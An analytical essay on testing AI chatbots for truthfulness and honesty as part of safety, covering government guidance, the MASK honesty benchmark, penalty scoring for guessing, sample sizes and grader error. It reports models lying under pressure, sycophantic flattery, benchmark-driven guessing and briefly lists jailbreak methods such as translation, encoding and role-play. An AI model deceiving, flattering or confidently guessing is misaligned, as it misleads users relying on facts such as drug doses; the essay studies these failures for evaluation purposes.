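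IMDA advises developers to start with how people will use the application. A medical chatbot that summarises patients' histories might leave out something important or invent a condition, and one that advises on how urgently someone needs care might suggest the wrong treatment. Developers then compare the chatbot's answers with reference answers, including on questions where accuracy is critical, such as doses. They also check that it declines questions outside its subject. For example, a shop's chatbot should explain the refund policy for a television but decline to say whether parents are responsible for their children's crimes.

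The weak point is the pass mark. IMDA rejects a universal one and lets each organisation set its own, preferably before testing, so that nobody can change it to suit the results. This is sensible for products that differ so much, but it lets the developer of the painkiller chatbot decide how many wrong doses are too many. IMDA also observes that organisations generally treat a risk as serious if it threatens their reputation or legal position, which is different from whether it threatens the child.

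The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) defines AI safety more broadly, to include fairness, privacy, security and transparency. It sets out ten perspectives from which developers should evaluate a system. One is the prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation, for which the institute asks developers to provide accurate information and to have a way of checking the facts in a system's output. The institute considers this part of safety because false output can lead users into wrong decisions and damage their property or state of mind. Another perspective covers high-risk uses. For these, the institute asks whether a system can avoid harming a user's life or body even when the user does exactly what the developer intended. A system that answered the parent's question wrongly would fail on both.

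When the institute revised the guide in July 2026, it kept all ten perspectives and added two for AI agents. The new edition, Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), warns that if an early step in an agent's long chain of reasoning is wrong, later steps may amplify the error. An agent might also buy and sell based on false information without any person intervening. There is then no human reader to catch the error, which makes the comparison with a car much closer.

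The institute's suggested tests of accuracy are less convincing than its reasons for having them. One test asks different systems the same factual question and checks whether their answers mean the same thing. But systems that learned from the same web pages may share the same mistake, so agreement between them is a poor test of correctness. The institute does warn evaluators to make sure that their reference documents are factual, and a working group is building better tests. In its May 2026 slides, *偽情報・誤情報分科会* (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026), the group separates hallucination, which it judges by accuracy and faithfulness to sources, from misinformation, which it judges by social effects and manipulative use. This division is useful because a factual error, such as a wrong dose, can cause harm even when nobody is trying to manipulate anyone.

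The international scientific assessments of AI safety also count unreliable output as a risk. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted the taxonomy of failures by Raji and colleagues in a chapter on risks. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has a section on reliability, defined as how far a system functions as its developer or user intends. The failures it lists include inaccurate medical information, outdated accounts of events and faulty computer code. As Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* explains, the report groups these failures with loss of control as risks from malfunctions, and concludes that no combination of current methods eliminates the failures. The report assesses the evidence for governments but doesn't tell them what to test.

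### A developer and the attorneys general

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily, then withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI announced that its safety review would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as problems that could block a launch. It promised to act on them even if it could measure them only indirectly and users seemed to like the model. A leading developer thus accepted that a model may be too unreliable to release safely. But the announcement gave no error rate at which OpenAI would hold a model back, and outsiders can't check how it applies the policy.

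In December 2025, the attorneys general of dozens of US states and territories wrote to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test models for such outputs before release and to accept independent audits. The letter only partially supports testing whether models get facts such as drug doses right, because the attorneys general were mainly worried about chatbots that encourage a vulnerable person's delusions or suicidal thoughts. Still, they were asking for safety tests of ordinary conversations in which nobody is attacking the system or planning a crime.

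### Keeping "safety" from covering everything

Critics object that if factual errors count as safety failures, almost any chatbot mistake would be one. A wrong release date for a film would be counted alongside a recipe for a nerve agent, and readers would learn nothing from a report of 5,000 "safety failures".

Singapore's starter kit shows that the category of safety failures can expand. One of IMDA's case studies is a company whose software estimates the carbon emissions of hotels. The company named inaccuracy as its main risk, because clients and auditors would lose trust in it if its figures were wrong. That is a good commercial reason to test, but wrong emissions figures for a hotel don't hurt anyone. IMDA is also developing a benchmark of general facts about Singapore. Much of what the kit recommends concerns reliability, which its title lists alongside safety.

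Supporters of broad testing can reply that the severity of the possible harm limits what testers need to cover. ISO already defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, and it counts a weakness in a car as a functional insufficiency only if the weakness contributes to dangerous behaviour or prevents the car from handling foreseeable misuse. A navigation system that mispronounces street names performs badly, but that isn't a safety problem. By the same rule, a tester would ignore an error in a film's date and examine an error in a dose.

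IMDA suggests judging severity by signs such as whether a wrong answer could affect someone's health or chances in life, whether children or other vulnerable people are among those affected, and whether the public uses the application. It also describes Litmus, a testing service for the Singapore government's own chatbots, which applies different standards to different errors. Litmus sends a chatbot up to 1,600 prompts, and the default target is for at least 95% of the replies to be safe. But a single piece of harmful specialist advice, such as a wrong dose, calls for investigation however good the overall score.

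Another way to set the limit is to choose questions whose answers bear on safety. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Chinese SafetyQA*, a benchmark of short questions in Chinese with definite answers, on subjects such as health, law and rumours. They tested more than 30 models. The benchmark measures whether a model answers questions about dangerous subjects correctly, whereas most safety benchmarks measure whether it refuses to discuss them. A model that refuses to help a poisoner may still be wrong about which dose is poisonous. The questions are specific to China, however, so a good score is little evidence that a model would give correct British dosing advice.

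Severity doesn't sharply separate safety failures from other errors. A tenant given the wrong deadline for an appeal could lose her home without being physically injured. Japan's institute would count that as a safety failure because its definition of safety covers property and state of mind, but a tester concerned only with physical injury would not. Testers also have to consider frequency, because a minor error that reaches millions of people can do more total damage than a grave one that reaches three. For general models, they have to guess which uses will be common.

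Somebody therefore has to decide how much harm is too much, and ISO acknowledges that this is a social judgment. But the narrow view requires a similar decision, since legislators in California and New York had to choose a casualty threshold for their laws.

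## The case for testing honesty and stated uncertainty instead of truth

A tester needs an answer key to mark answers right or wrong, and some questions have no key that everyone accepts. For example, published daily limits for paracetamol range from 60 to 90 mg per kilogram, so the limit for a 12 kg two-year-old could be anywhere from 720 to 1,080 mg. Anyone marking a chatbot's answer about that limit has to choose a figure.

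Supporters of a middle position would test honesty and stated uncertainty instead. They would check whether the chatbot gives the parent the same figure that it gives when nothing pushes it towards a different one, and whether it admits when it isn't sure.

They also doubt that accuracy is a good measure of safety. Accuracy tends to rise as developers train larger models, so a better score may only show that a model is more capable. Ren and colleagues argue that safety risks come from a model's propensities (what it tends to do), which can be bad however much it knows. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, similarly covers only work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". An honesty test fits that description better than a general knowledge quiz does. But the same document describes safe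 AI as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure", and a chatbot that gives wrong doses isn't reliable.

### Why Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness

In 2021, Evans and colleagues distinguished honesty from truthfulness but recommended rules for truthfulness because they doubted that honesty rules would be enough.

A developer who wanted to mislead people could build a system whose beliefs nobody can read, so no tester could show that it was dishonest. Beliefs are also hard to locate in a product made of many connected models. Evans and colleagues compare such a product to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false, in which case the company has arguably lied even though the spokesperson hasn't.

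They also worried about what they called strategic delusion. If developers reward a system both for honesty and for making a false statement, it may learn to believe the statement. Suppose the pharmacy chain trains its chatbot on advertising until it recommends the expensive brand even in reply to a neutral question. Parents still waste their money, and a truthfulness test would catch the error, but the chatbot now passes the honesty test it used to fail.

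Evans and colleagues proposed a standard against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. A tester would consider what information the system had and what AI systems of the time could understand, but not why it made the statement. A wrong dose from a chatbot with access to the NHS table would be negligent, while one copied from a misprinted leaflet might not be. They preferred this standard to a rule against only harmful falsehoods because tracing a statement's effects takes a lot of work and some victims never learn that they have grounds for complaint.

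Evans and colleagues suggested that certification bodies assess systems against this standard and adjudication bodies rule on disputed statements, with either industry or government in charge. They feared that political interests would capture these bodies and use them for censorship and propaganda, or that the rulings would entrench current opinion, including its mistakes. They therefore wanted the rules to target only egregious untruths and to leave AI systems free to propose unconventional theories.

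One reader of the summary that Evans and colleagues posted online still had doubts, and cited two verdicts by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The site gave a rating of "false" to Donald Trump's statement that there were "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot, and "half true" to Joe Biden's statement that people vaccinated against the coronavirus "cannot spread it to you". The reader thought PolitiFact had taken Trump literally and Biden loosely. Another commenter replied that "whatsoever" rules out a loose reading, and the discussion moved on to whether "cannot" is weaker than "can never".

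An honesty tester could avoid ruling on either politician by checking only whether a model gives the same answer about the riot with and without pressure. The tester would still have to decide whether two differently worded answers agree.

### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

Ren and colleagues built their benchmark, MASK, to make this comparison on a large scale. It has 1,500 examples, 500 of them kept private so that developers can't train on them. In a typical example, a request such as one for a press statement gives the model a reason to contradict what it says about a checkable fact when asked without pressure. For yes-or-no facts, the tester also asks two related questions without pressure. If the answers given without pressure conflict, the model counts as having no belief about the fact, so it can't lie about it. A second language model records what each reply asserts, and a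 vague phrase such as "some people say" counts as no assertion. A program then finds lies by comparing the assertion made under pressure with the belief, and scores accuracy by comparing the belief with the correct answer.

Whether a model has lied therefore doesn't depend on the correct answer. One of the facts in MASK is the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A model that believes the rate was 20%, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. A model that believes the correct figure but writes 5% in the press statement has lied.

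Ren and colleagues tested about 30 models in early 2025. The results for five of them, in per cent, were:

| Model | Accurate | Lied | Stated its belief | Evaded or had no belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2 | 26.6 | 47.6 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 44.5 | 21.8 | 33.7 |
| Grok 2 | 72.5 | 63.0 | 14.2 | 22.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.6 | 21.5 | 27.5 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0 | 13.1 | 13.9 | 73.0 |

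GPT-4o was more than twice as accurate as Llama 2 7B, a small older model, but it also lied about twice as often. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Testing only accuracy would have missed the lower honesty of these models.

But the headline honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, which favours ignorant models. Llama 3.2 1B got the best score, mainly because it usually avoided the question or had no consistent belief. When Ren and colleagues excluded examples where a model had no belief, the negative correlation became weaker. It disappeared when they also ran each scenario ten times and counted even one lie as a failure. The results are therefore good evidence that larger models weren't more honest, but weak evidence that they were less honest.

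The labels are fairly reliable. When Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its role after the scenarios and asked whether it had lied. Its answers matched their labels in 83.6% of the clear cases.

MASK wouldn't catch the painkiller chatbot lying if it praised the expensive brand and never mentioned the identical cheap one, because Ren and colleagues count lies of omission as evasion. MASK also leaves out subjects on which people disagree, because its designers wanted to test for lies about verifiable facts. The method could in principle work without an answer key, but its designers haven't shown that it works on disputed questions, where testers most need it.

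### Later scores and the choice of what counts as a lie

Models have improved much on this test. The best honesty score on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which is based on the 500 private examples, is about 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 gets 95% when it reasons before it answers, compared with 57% for GPT-4.5 Preview and 45% for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Gaps this large suggest that honesty under pressure depends heavily on how developers train a model, as Ren and colleagues had suspected.

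The top scores are less impressive than they look. Scale Labs notes that about 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model, are evasive or come from a model with no clear belief. A model that scores 96% may therefore have stated its belief in only 61% to 71% of cases. If the automatic judges still disagree with people on about one example in seven, a difference of a point or two between leading models means little.

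Some developers run their own versions. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 1.90%, nearly three times the 0.67% of Grok 4.5, although the newer model is more capable at most tasks. Neither figure can be compared with the 63% for Grok 2, because xAI no longer counts a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role.

The change is reasonable, since an actor who plays a liar isn't lying. But if a pharmacy chain tells its chatbot to act as a keen salesman, one grader might call the false claim about the expensive brand role-play, while another might call it a lie to a customer. Testing for honesty therefore avoids some disputes about what is true but creates others about what counts as a lie. In this case, the developer decided what counted as a lie for its own model.

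A developer can also ignore its own limit. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, xAI published a framework that capped dishonesty on MASK at 50%. A week later it announced the release of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9%. xAI said it didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* treats the score as an indicator to track, not a test that a model must pass. An independent tester responsible for honesty could at least hold every developer to the same definition and limit.

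### Whether a model has a belief to report

The method depends on the model having a belief, and critics can object that it may not have one. A language model produces likely text, and its answers can change with the wording of a question. The tester may then just be comparing one model's answers to two different prompts, and calling one a belief and the other a lie would add nothing. Evans and colleagues thought it was unclear which beliefs, if any, people could ascribe to GPT-3, a leading model of the time.

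Ren and colleagues reply that their consistency checks exclude such cases. Larger models pass these checks more often, so the objection is weaker for current systems than it was for GPT-3. They also cite research on models' internals, which found that a model trained on the board game Othello kept a representation of the board and that Llama 2 models have structured representations of time and space.

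They also tried to make models more honest by changing their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They recorded a model's activations on the same text with a prompt to be honest and with a prompt to be dishonest, then trained the model to shift its activations in the direction that separated the honest set from the dishonest one. This raised the honesty score by 6.6% for Llama 2 7B and 13.1% for the larger Llama 2 13B, which suggests that something inside the models corresponds to honest answering. But a plain instruction to be honest raised the scores by 12.2% and 8.8%, so changing the activations worked better only for the 13B model. Other researchers have since used MASK in similar work, including *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025).

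There is similar evidence about uncertainty. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examines the internal mechanism that leads a model to answer when it should abstain. In Qwen 4B, raising the strength of an intervention from 1 to 3 cut the rate of such errors from 38% to 15%. In Gemma 4B, the rate fell only from 43% to 41%. At extreme strengths, the benefit largely disappeared in most of the ten models.

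These findings make it hard to deny that models have internal states that track facts or uncertainty. But they don't show that a tester can read a definite belief for every question, which a certificate of honesty would require. They also don't solve the problem of strategic delusion, because if the pharmacy's chatbot has come to believe the advertising, even a perfect reading of its internal states will only confirm that it is sincere.

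Sometimes a model has no belief about the answer to a question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Under MASK's rules, the model would have no stable belief here, so its answers would not count as lies. But anyone who asked once would have received a false date with no hint of doubt, so testers also need to check whether a model admits what it doesn't know.

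### A scoring rule that rewards admitted ignorance

Kalai and colleagues blame the problem partly on tests. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess scores *p* points on average. Guessing therefore scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever *p* is above zero, even if the model picks a birthday at random and has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine scored answers this way. Developers who train their models to do well on such tests are in effect training them to guess instead of admitting they don't know.

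Kalai and colleagues propose to penalise wrong answers. The tester chooses a confidence threshold *t* and announces it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for an answer is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

A model should answer only if this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*), which is positive, gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. The model should therefore answer only when *p* is greater than *t*.

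If the threshold is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this case, but that would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.) For a model that is 90% confident, answering would score 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, so it should answer. At 60% confidence, the average would be 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should respond "I don't know."

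Suppose two chatbots with identical knowledge take a test of 100 dose questions. Each has a 90% chance of being right on 60 of the questions and a 40% chance on the other 40. One always answers, while the other answers only when it is more than 75% sure. A third chatbot refuses every question. Their expected results are:

| Chatbot | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Ordinary score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
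|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Answers when more than 75% sure | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54 | 36 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The chatbot that gives 30 wrong doses scores highest by a wide margin under ordinary scoring, but lowest under the new rule, below even the chatbot that refuses everything. The cautious chatbot now scores highest because the rule still rewards right answers.

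Exam boards have used similar penalties, for example in India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues think the threshold must appear in the instructions, because how cautious a model should be depends on it. A tester can then repeat the questions at several thresholds and check whether the model's errors fall as the threshold rises. This shows how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, without requiring it to state a percentage.

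The rule also lets safety testers account for the severity of errors. A threshold of 0.5 deducts 1 point for an error, which may be right for a question about a film's release date. A threshold of 0.99 deducts 99 points, which is closer to what a parent would want for a question about a child's dose. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harm, because the harm depends on the use and the user. That is true of a general benchmark, but a tester assessing a children's medicine chatbot knows both fairly well.

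The scheme is still crude. It penalises a slightly wrong dose as heavily as a tenfold overdose. It also doesn't account for useful replies such as "Which bottle do you have?" Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that asking questions is one of many ways to signal uncertainty.

A bigger problem for the middle position is that testers need the correct answers to know when to apply the penalty. MASK can detect a lie even when the correct answer is unknown, but nobody can tell whether a model's confidence is justified without knowing how often the model is right. Testers could score stated uncertainty on questions with settled answers and hope that the results also hold for disputed ones. The US government already asks that the language models it buys acknowledge uncertainty, and anyone who enforces such a rule will face this difficulty.

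Testing stated uncertainty can't replace testing truth, but testers should take stated uncertainty into account when they score accuracy. A government body that added ordinary right-or-wrong tests to its safety checks would give developers one more reason to build models that guess.

### Whether greater accuracy leads to misplaced trust

Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue more broadly against relying on accuracy. They describe an "accuracy paradox", in which efforts to reduce hallucination by improving accuracy can worsen existing harms or create new ones. As a chatbot's answers become more accurate, users trust it more and check it less, so its remaining errors do more damage. They accept that developers should still improve accuracy, but want regulators to add other safeguards, such as expressions of uncertainty.

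The argument is conceptual, but some arithmetic shows when it would hold. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, users check 80% of its answers, and checking always reveals an error. Users will act on 2 wrong answers in every 100. If the developer cuts the error rate to 1% and users stop checking altogether, they will act on 1 in 100, which is still an improvement. But if they had been checking 95% of answers before the change, they would have acted on 1 wrong answer in 200, so the more accurate chatbot would double the number of wrong answers they act on.

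If errors fall tenfold, the paradox holds only if users previously checked more than nine in ten answers. Few parents are likely to be that careful, so most would benefit from the more accurate chatbot. The paradox is more plausible in a hospital where a pharmacist reviews every suggested dose but might stop after months without a mistake. It could also hold with less checking if the remaining errors were more harmful than the old ones.

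Several of the cases that Li and colleagues describe don't support the paradox, because they involve factual errors that greater accuracy would have prevented. An Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a discount after his flight, and ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man that he had murdered his children.

Li and colleagues are more convincing about answers that mislead without a clear factual error. Their list of hallucinations includes flattery, oversimplification and "consensus illusion", in which a model presents one view as if everyone shared it. If the painkiller chatbot told a parent that the daily limit was 75 mg per kilogram, it would pass a test whose answer key gave that figure, but the parent would not learn that other sources recommend 60 or 90.

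Admitting uncertainty would fix that answer, but it could also lead users to trust other answers too much. A parent who has seen the chatbot say "I don't know" about one medicine has more reason to believe it when it sounds sure about the next. If the chatbot has learned the wrong dose table and answers confidently from it, that parent may be less likely to check the label.

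## Whether truthfulness can be tested in the way safety is tested

Truthfulness and safety testers face most of the same difficulties. Testing truthfulness seems different because even a test of stated uncertainty needs an answer key, whereas a safety tester can recognise a dangerous reply without knowing the answer to every question. But for a question like the parent's about paracetamol, truth is often easier to test than safety.

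### Answer keys for truth and for harm

Software engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described "non-testable programs", whose correct output is unknown or impractical to determine. People write some of these programs because they don't know the answer. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the challenge of telling correct from incorrect behaviour on a given input the "test oracle problem". Much of what people ask a general chatbot is non-testable in Weyuker's sense, including questions such as "Will my landlord back down?", to which no tester has the right answer.

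One partial remedy is metamorphic testing, in which a tester who doesn't know the right output checks whether several outputs are consistent with each other. If one liquid is about twice as strong as another, the same child should get about half as much of the stronger one. A chatbot that recommends 7.5 ml of either liquid for a two-year-old breaks this rule, so a tester could catch the error without the NHS table. The test would miss a chatbot that doubled the dose of both liquids, because the ratio between them would still be right.

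Safety testers have no agreed answer key for "harmful" either. If someone asks how much paracetamol damages the liver, two sensible graders could disagree about whether a true reply is harmful, because it could help a parent prevent an overdose or help a poisoner cause one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends on how testers try to draw out the harm and how they score the replies, as well as on the model, so a stricter grader will find a higher rate in the same model. A reply giving the paracetamol dose for a two-year-old is easier to grade, because testers can look up the NHS dose.

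The quality of the answer key therefore depends more on the particular question than on whether the test covers truthfulness or safety. Testers have good keys for drug doses and poor ones for forecasts and for borderline requests about poisons. Questions such as the daily limit for paracetamol, on which sources differ, fall in between. A tester can accept any figure within the published range, which avoids taking sides but makes the test less demanding.

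### The range of questions and the worst reply

No list of questions covers everything a general chatbot might get wrong, but a truth tester can choose a few subjects, as safety testers do when they choose nerve agents and malware. Safety tests can't cover every case either, because an attacker can phrase one dangerous request in countless ways. Kaur cites published attacks that put the request in the past tense, translated it, encoded it or hid it in role-play, and warns that a model may have learned to refuse particular wordings without learning to avoid the harm.

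Accuracy testers usually report an average, while safety testers usually search for the worst reply they can get. A developer might be content with a chatbot that gets 98% of film release dates right, but not with one that refuses 98% of requests for instructions to make a nerve agent. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

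Parents, unlike attackers, don't look for questions that produce wrong answers. The number of children who get a wrong dose depends on how often the chatbot errs on the questions parents ask, so its average error rate on those questions is the right thing to measure. Testers can also look for the worst case by varying ages, bottles and wordings until the chatbot recommends a tenfold overdose.

A search can prove that a failure exists but not that none does. The strength of the evidence from a search that finds nothing depends on how often the searchers break unsafe models and how often they break acceptable ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a red team (a group that attacks a system in order to test it) breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. This team is nine times as likely to find nothing in an acceptable model as in an unsafe one. For a team that breaks 90% of unsafe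 models and 85% of acceptable ones, the ratio is only 1.5. Developers could estimate how often their procedure works by trying it on a model they know to be dangerous. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

Testers can check how well truthfulness tests catch errors more easily than they can check safety tests. They can plant wrong drug doses in a copy of the chatbot and see how many their questions uncover.

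### Why a truthfulness test has to count refusals

Computer scientists also use "safety" in a formal sense, unrelated to injury, that helps explain what a truthfulness test must include. Leslie Lamport distinguished safety from "liveness" in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider defined liveness precisely in *Defining Liveness* (1985), treating a run of a program as a sequence of states. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Any violation occurs at an identifiable point in the run, and nothing later can undo it. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, which remains possible whatever has happened so far in the run.

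Under the definition, almost anything can count as the bad thing, as long as it happens at a definite point. A false statement qualifies, because the chatbot still made it even if it is corrected later. "Never assert a falsehood" is therefore a safety property, with the same logical form as "never help a poisoner". According to the software newsletter Computer Things, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. So a chatbot that never replies satisfies both of these.

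To "answer correctly", the painkiller chatbot must never give a wrong dose, and it must also eventually give a dose. Alpern and Schneider discuss a similar requirement for programs, called total correctness. A program must never finish with a wrong result, which is a safety property, and it must finish, which is a liveness property. They prove that every property of a program is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

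A test cannot show that a chatbot has failed to answer "eventually", because even after an hour of silence it might still answer. Testers therefore need a deadline, such as the end of the first reply, or of the third if the chatbot may ask which bottle the parent has. Strictly speaking, "answer by the third reply" is another safety property, because missing a deadline is an identifiable event, but a chatbot violates this one by staying silent.

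Testers should report both the share of answers that were wrong and the number of questions the chatbot answered. For example, the chatbot that answered only when it was more than 75% sure was wrong in 10% of its answers, but it left 40 of the 100 questions unanswered. A scoring rule that penalises wrong answers can combine these figures, but then a reader can't tell whether a middling score comes from wrong answers or unanswered questions.

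For the same reason, safety tests need to count refusals. XSTest, one of the test sets that Kaur reviewed, includes 250 harmless prompts to measure how often a model refuses when it shouldn't.

### How much a clean test shows

Suppose a tester asks the painkiller chatbot *n* dose questions and finds no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p* and the answers are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

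Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. The approximation works for *n* above 30.

A tester needs about 30,000 answers with no such error to show that the chatbot gives a dangerous dose less than once in 10,000 answers. If one dangerous dose turns up, the upper bound on the error rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers tested, and the tester needs about 47,000 answers to show the same thing.

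Small tests prove very little by this standard. Two of the models that Levin and colleagues tested got all nine dose calculations right. Even if those nine were a random sample of such calculations, the exact 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 28%.

To estimate an ordinary error rate near *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² graded answers. For a rate near 10% and a margin of one percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.09/0.0001, or about 3,460 answers.

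| Claim about the chatbot | Graded answers needed |
|---|---|
| Dangerous doses in fewer than 1 in 100 answers, with none found | About 300 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000, with none found | About 3,000 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000, with none found | About 30,000 |
| Error rate near 10%, to within one point | About 3,460 |

The same arithmetic applies to wrong doses and weapons recipes, and many safety tests are too small to detect rare failures reliably. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Another, AdvBench, has 520. A model that gave a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of passing AdvBench without a failure. Kaur concludes that such tests are good enough for common harms, but that no test of feasible size could provide much reassurance about very rare ones.

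A test that finds no harmful output also doesn't show that any danger exists. In that case, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the standard exact method gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of harmful output. The painkiller chatbot's true error rate could be anywhere from zero to just under the upper bound.

Truthfulness is easier to test than safety when the answer is a number. A program can check 30,000 doses against the NHS table in seconds, while an expert would need years to judge 30,000 sets of instructions for making a weapon.

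But 30,000 questions are rarely independent. A tester might write 1,200 questions about doses and reword each of them 25 times, and a chatbot that gets one version wrong will probably get others wrong too. Kaur gives a standard correction: divide the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each question and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 30,000 questions are equivalent to about 8,800 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 2,900.

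Testers also have to be clear about what they count. Anthropic reported that Claude 2, one of its older models, gave a reply worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. But Anthropic had collected five replies to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were bad. Kaur notes that readers therefore can't work out the share of bad replies, which is what matters to users.

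### Whether the questions stand for real use

All these figures apply only to the kind of questions the tester asked. Suppose all 30,000 questions name the bottle, and the chatbot never gives a dangerous dose. Suppose also that in real use one parent in five forgets to mention the bottle, and the chatbot assumes the wrong strength for half of them. One real answer in ten then contains a wrong dose. The bound of 1 in 10,000 is still correct for the tester's questions, but it doesn't apply to the parents' questions, and testing another million questions that name the bottle wouldn't change that.

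The same applies to the estimate from 3,460 answers. Its one-point margin of error covers only the random variation from sampling questions of the kind tested.

Safety test prompts can also differ from what users type. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular test sets with 9,089 real user queries, using two measures of text similarity. The test prompts scored 0.18 or 0.19 for similarity to one another but only about 0.06 for similarity to the real queries. A test of resistance to attack should resemble real attacks rather than everyday use, so this difference isn't necessarily a flaw. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can check whether the test prompts resemble them. The company that runs a dosing assistant, by contrast, can sample what parents typed last month. Before the first release it has no such record, and a pilot with a few hundred parents may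 be the best it can do.

Even a representative sample may not support the claim a company wants to make. Stanford HAI distinguishes a criterion, which testers can measure directly, from a construct, an abstract quality they can only infer. The share of NHS doses that a chatbot gets right is a criterion, while truthfulness and safety are constructs. Stanford HAI argues that developers claim too much when, for example, they cite GPQA, a respected set of science questions, as evidence of a general ability to reason.

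A company would be making the same mistake if it called its chatbot truthful because the chatbot had passed a test on medicine doses. The company could defend a narrower claim, such as that the chatbot "gives the NHS dose of paracetamol in at least 99% of conversations like those in our sample".

Public test questions are also a problem, because a model that has memorised the answers to 50 questions about NHS doses may still get a new one wrong. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep some questions secret, which would help with tests of both safety and truthfulness.

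### Graders that make mistakes

A program can grade an answer that is just a number, but chatbots usually reply in sentences. Testers therefore often use a second language model to grade the answers in both truthfulness and safety tests. The grader's errors then distort the results.

Suppose the painkiller chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong. The grader catches 90% of wrong answers, so it flags 18 of the 20. It also wrongly flags 3% of correct answers, or about 29 of the other 980. The reported error rate is therefore 4.7%, more than twice the true rate of 2%, and most of the flagged answers are correct.

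Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula from 1978. In terms of error rates, it is:

true error rate = (*r* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*)

Here *r* is the reported error rate, *c* is the share of wrong answers that the grader catches, and *f* is the share of correct answers that it wrongly flags. In the example, the formula gives (0.0474 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02, which is the true error rate.

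With this grader, the reported error rate is too high for chatbots whose true rate is below about 23% and too low for those above it. Raw scores therefore make the gap between good and bad chatbots look smaller than it is.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of *c* and *f*, which testers get by having people mark a sample of the same answers. If the grader wrongly flags 4% of correct answers instead of 3%, a reported rate of 4.7% implies a true rate of 0.9%. If it wrongly flags 2%, the implied true rate is 3.1%. Measuring *f* to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 human-checked correct answers, so using a model as the grader reduces the human work but doesn't remove it. Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in these estimates.

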